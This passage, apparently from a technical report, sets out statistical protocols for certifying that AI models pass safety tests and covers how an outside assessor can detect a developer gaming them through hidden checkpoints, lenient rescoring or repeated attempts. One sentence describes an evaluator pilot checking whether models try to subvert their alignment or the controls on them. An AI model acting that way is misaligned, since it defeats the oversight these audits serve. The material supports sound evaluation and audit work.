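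Shihab and colleagues caution that the guarantee concerns the judges' scores and does not show that people would consider the responses safe, and that it requires independent test units. In a separate study of simulated control tasks, the related COPS method's intervals were correct 95.7% of the time with independent units, but this fell to 91.8% and then 83.9% as the dependence between units increased.

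A reserved test is also easy to misuse after a failure. A patched model needs new items, and each further attempt is another chance of a false certificate. With 59 new items each time, a developer that tries three borderline models has a 14% chance of certifying at least one. The developer can keep the total chance of a false certificate below 5% by halving the significance level at each attempt, starting at 2.5%. The first three attempts then need 72, 86 and 99 clean items.

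### Which method to choose

The table shows how many more clean items candidate A needs after passing its first 40, if the developer drops B and C.

| Method | More clean items for A | When the developer may reallocate | Dependence allowed | Error rate controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, 5% divided by three | 40 | Never, though it may drop candidates that can no longer pass | Between candidates | Familywise |
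| Combination test, product rule | 74 | Between a few large stages | Between candidates | Familywise |
| 119-item plan with exact changes | 44 | After any item | Between candidates | Familywise |
| E-values | 59 | After any item, with no fixed end | Between candidates, and within templates if averaged | Familywise, at any stopping time |
| Reserved final test | 59 | Freely before the freeze, never after | Any kind before the freeze | For the selected model |

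None of these methods is valid if the final items repeat earlier ones. For cheap automated tests, the reserved final test is the best choice. It needs 15 more items than the 119-item plan, but an outsider can check it easily, and mistakes during exploration cannot invalidate it.

Those 15 items matter if each one is a long agent task that experts have to review. If the developer can name its candidates and write down a plan, it should use the planned test and use exact conditional error rates to make any changes to it. E-values are better when the developer expects to reallocate test effort constantly or doesn't know when the budget will run out. They also avoid the normal approximation that makes the reweighted tests unreliable for rare failures.

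Standard combination tests therefore have a narrower role than their popularity in medicine might suggest. They are most useful when the stages produce ordinary p-values from different kinds of analysis, as in a two-stage uplift trial whose second stage needs a new design. Brannath and Fischer list the direct use of p-values among the main advantages of these tests, since standard tests already exist for many such problems. For simple pass/fail items, the developer can calculate the probabilities exactly and usually needs fewer items with another method.

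## Writing the protocol and checking it

A certificate based on 114 clean items could come from a valid combination test or from a developer that tried ten checkpoints and changed its rules twice. The results look the same, so an outside assessor can tell the two apart only if the developer wrote down its rules before testing the first item and recorded what it did afterwards.

### What the developer has to fix in advance

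The written plan, or *protocol*, must settle every choice that could turn a refusal into a certificate if the developer waited to see results before choosing. The table shows a completed protocol for the running example with three candidates.

| Fixed before the first item | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Candidates | A, B and C, each with its weights, system prompt, sampling settings and safeguards |
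| Unsafe hypothesis | A failure rate of 5% or more on items from a named source |
| Error rate | 5% familywise |
| First stage | The same 40 items for each candidate |
| Scoring | A written definition of failure, one version of the judge, and aborted runs count as failures |
| Local tests | Bonferroni, for all seven joint hypotheses |
| Combination rule | Product of the two stagewise p-values, with a cutoff of 0.0087 |
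| Early stopping | No certificate after the first stage, and none for a dropped candidate |
| Item bank | 40 templates for the first stage and 145 others for the second, one item from each |

A developer that uses the inverse normal rule also has to fix the weights in advance, because it could otherwise give more weight to whichever stage went better. If it uses e-values, it has to fix its betting strategy, and if it uses a selective test, it has to fix the selection rule.

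The protocol can leave open which candidates continue, how many items each one gets and the reasons for these decisions, but the developer has to record the choices before the second stage begins. For example, if A has no failures in the first stage and continues alone, the developer can require no failures in 74 items, or allow one failure in 112 or two in 145. It can't start with 74 items and move to 112 after a failure, because that would add a stage that isn't in the protocol.

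The developer can file the protocol with an outside assessor. If there is none, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the protocol (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text) and release the protocol itself later.

### Which candidates belong to the family

The list of candidates, or *family*, is the weakest part of the protocol, because the developer writes the list and the guarantee covers only the candidates on it. If the developer tried ten checkpoints and listed three, the guarantee does not cover the other seven.

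With a Bonferroni correction, a fixed plan requires each candidate to pass 80 items without a failure when there are three candidates, and 104 when there are ten. Suppose the developer runs 40 items on each of ten checkpoints, declares the three with the fewest failures as its candidates, and certifies any of the three that passes all 80 items, including the first 40. If all ten checkpoints are borderline and their results are independent, the developer has a 15% chance of issuing at least one false certificate, although its protocol states 5%.

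The developer may still screen any number of checkpoints on items from other templates, as it could before a reserved final test. A workable rule is to list every model that answers an item from the certification bank before the developer files its list. A model with a new system prompt or safeguard counts as a new candidate, since the change can affect its failure rate.

Declaring all ten checkpoints is valid but makes the 40 first-stage items almost worthless. Ten times A's first-stage p-value of 0.1285 is more than 1, so under the product rule A would need 93 clean items in the second stage, as many as if it had failed all of the first 40. A developer with ten checkpoints should therefore screen them on other items and declare a short list, or use a reserved final test.

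### The log and the item bank

To check the family, an assessor needs to know which models the developer ran on which items. The log should give each run's start time, item, raw output and score, with a hash of the model's weights and its configuration. It must also include crashed and abandoned runs. An assessor who sees only the final model cannot reconstruct this history. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release.

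A developer that keeps its own log can also leave runs out of it. Having an outside custodian hold the test items is safer. The custodian releases the first-stage items only after the developer has filed its list of candidates and their hashes, and the second-stage items only after the developer has filed that stage's design. The developer could still run the released items on a fourth checkpoint, but it could no longer add that checkpoint to the list. This keeps the family fixed even if the log is incomplete.

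If the candidates run on the developer's own servers, the developer sees every prompt sent to them. The custodian therefore has to retire each item, and all others from the same template, after one protocol. Replacing them is expensive for long agent tasks, where writing a new environment may cost more than running the model.

Without a custodian, the developer can publish a hash of the whole item bank and use a later public random number to choose the items. This prevents the developer from picking easy items after seeing results, but not from trying the whole bank on its checkpoints beforehand.

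### Late candidates and repeated attempts

A checkpoint that appears after the developer has filed its list can enter only if the protocol reserved a place for it, because the joint hypotheses must include it from the start. Otherwise it has to wait for the next protocol. In a fixed plan with three candidates, reserving two extra places raises the number of clean items required per candidate from 80 to 90, even if the developer never fills those places.

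The next protocol counts as another attempt. A developer that tests a new borderline model every month, with 59 new items each time, has a 45% chance of certifying at least one within a year. An attempt should count from when the custodian releases the first item. Otherwise the developer could abandon tests that start badly and report only the others.

If the developer halves the significance level at each attempt, as with repeated reserved tests, the tenth attempt needs 194 clean items. A gentler schedule gives attempt $k$ a level of

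$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

These levels never add up to more than 5%. The first three attempts need 72, 94 and 107 clean items, and the tenth needs 151. The developer has to choose the schedule before the first attempt.

The protocol also has to define when the count starts again. A patched version of a failed model clearly belongs to the same series. A model trained from scratch a year later arguably does not, though a regulator that wants to limit false certificates across all of a developer's releases might count it anyway.

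### What drug regulators require

A drug company also designs, pays for and profits from the trial that decides whether its product is approved. Drug regulators agree on common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose draft E20 guideline shows how they handle this conflict of interest in adaptive trials.

FDA's draft covers only changes that the company planned before the trial. The company has to specify the candidate treatments, the number and timing of interim analyses, and the rule for combining evidence across stages. The company also describes how it expects to choose between treatments, but the draft recommends methods that remain valid if the company chooses differently, for instance because the more effective dose turns out to have a safety problem. A combination test fits this recommendation well, although it would also allow unplanned redesigns, which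 the draft does not cover.

Regulators are more wary of frequent reallocation. If patients who join later are healthier, and a larger share of them receive the new drug, the drug can look effective when it is not. The draft suggests reallocating only once or a few times, with fixed weights for the stages. In a model test, the judge, the tools or the simulated environment might change even though the model is frozen, so a developer should keep those fixed too.

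The company must also control the type I error, and simulations alone are weak evidence that it has. FDA suggests running 100,000 or more simulated trials per scenario, and notes that nobody can simulate every scenario in which a drug has no benefit. A developer whose test items are independent and scored pass/fail can often calculate the error rate exactly instead.

The strictest rules concern who sees the interim results. A separate statistical group prepares them, an independent committee reviews them, and the company usually learns only the committee's recommendation. Even that can reveal too much, since someone who knows the rule for changing the sample size can work backwards from the new size to the interim result. The draft therefore suggests rules with only a few possible outcomes. If the company gets some access, it has to record who saw which data.

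ICH endorsed the draft E20 guideline for consultation in June 2025. In May 2026, FDA still listed it as a draft and "Not for implementation". It is unclear whether ICH has finalised it since then.

The European Medicines Agency received 22 comments on the draft. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that industry groups welcomed common rules but objected to having to provide a special justification for adaptive designs. The European pharmaceutical federation EFPIA wrote that "sponsors should not be constantly challenged to justify adaptive designs". A statisticians' group complained that justifying an adaptive design seems to take much more effort than justifying a fixed one. Contract research organisations asked for less exhaustive comparisons with alternative designs, which particularly burden small companies.

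None of these objections concerns error control itself. The complaint about justification is less convincing for AI tests. A fixed plan or a reserved final test often needs fewer items than a combination test, so a developer should be able to explain why it chose the more complicated method.

### When the developer sees every result

An AI developer usually runs the tests on its own computers and reads the results as they arrive. It can follow the rules on prespecification and error control as written, but it can't easily avoid seeing the interim results.

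This is not a problem for choosing candidates, because a combination test leaves that choice open. But regulators restrict access to interim results because people who know them may behave differently in ways that are "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". Doctors in a drug trial might recruit different patients, for example, and a developer running a safety test might score an ambiguous transcript more leniently, rerun a crashed task or repair a test environment after an awkward failure.

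Such decisions can matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose A needs 74 clean items, and reviewers who know this convince themselves that a single failure should count as clean. The test then in effect allows one failure, and a borderline A passes the second stage 11% of the time instead of 2.2%.

Blind scoring prevents much of this. Reviewers should see each transcript without knowing which candidate produced it, which stage it belongs to or how many failures there have been. They should also review a random sample of passes, because reviewing only failures can only lower the failure count. Freezing the weights and having an outside party hold the test items deals with most of the remaining opportunities. If scoring needs people who know the model well, the developer could let an outsider decide disputed cases.

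### What the current outside evaluators can check

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's written argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. Such a review depends on expert judgement, while an assessor can check much of a combination test by recomputing it.

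OpenAI followed in November with pilots for four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover areas such as scope, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

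The pilots give evaluators different access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining models during training, evaluation and internal use. The team could learn which checkpoints OpenAI tested, though its aim is to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to review selected alignment evaluations, some models (including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally) and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or decline. A selection of evaluations cannot show that a family is complete, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It may also run some of its own evaluations, and could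 hold the items for those itself.

Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which presumably include any checkpoint that OpenAI tested and dropped. Transluce could therefore find seven undeclared checkpoints and be unable to publish their results. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the unredacted report.

Transluce's published terms cover access and independence, which an assessor needs to check a protocol. They do not require OpenAI to have a protocol, and they set no error rate for safety claims.

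### What state law requires

California and New York laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Illinois adds annual audits by independent third parties, which the other two states do not require (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include a log of test runs.

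The Act's provisions on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports set no error rate. They require the developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules. But the developer must also comply with its own published framework. If that framework included a 5% limit on false certification and the protocol for achieving it, the auditor would have to check whether the developer had kept to both.

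This would be weaker than supervision during the test. An annual auditor will often arrive after the release, too late to hold back any items. "Substantial" compliance is also a loose standard for a procedure in which rescoring a single failure can raise the error rate fivefold. The frameworks only have to cover catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They usually wouldn't have to cover a certificate about an agent that deletes files.

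### A checklist for the assessor

Some of these signs prove a violation, while others only give the assessor a reason to ask for an explanation. A sharp improvement between the stages doesn't prove a violation, but it is worth asking about, because the winner's curse should make the selected candidates do somewhat worse on average in the second stage.

| Rule | Sign of a violation |
|---|---|
| The developer files the protocol before the first item | The log contains a run from before the filing date, or the file no longer matches its hash |
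| The family includes every model that answers bank items before the filing | The log shows such a model outside the list, or the released model's hash is not on it |
| The threshold, source and definition of failure stay the same | The certificate names a different failure rate or source, or reviewers used two definitions |
| Each template belongs to one stage | Near-identical prompts appear in both stages |
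| The developer applies the filed tests, formula and weights | Recomputing the p-values from the log gives a different verdict, or the weights follow the actual sample sizes |
| The developer respects its early-stopping bounds | It certifies a candidate after the first stage without a bound that allows this, or continues past a binding stop |
| The developer fixes the second stage before its first item | The number of runs differs from the recorded design, or testing ends as soon as the p-value is low enough |
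| Candidates stay frozen | A hash or system prompt changes between the stages |
| Every first run counts | Item numbers are missing, or a later run replaces a failure |
| Reviewers score blind, with one version of the judge | They change many failures to passes but hardly any passes to failures, or the judge's version changes |
| Both stages draw from the same source | A candidate's failure rate falls sharply in the second stage |
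| Late candidates use reserved places | A candidate's hash is newer than the list, and the protocol reserved no place for it |
| Every attempt counts | The custodian has released more batches than the developer reports, or a second attempt again uses the full 5% |
| The certificate states the family, the number of attempts and the type of error rate | It gives only the winner's failures and items |
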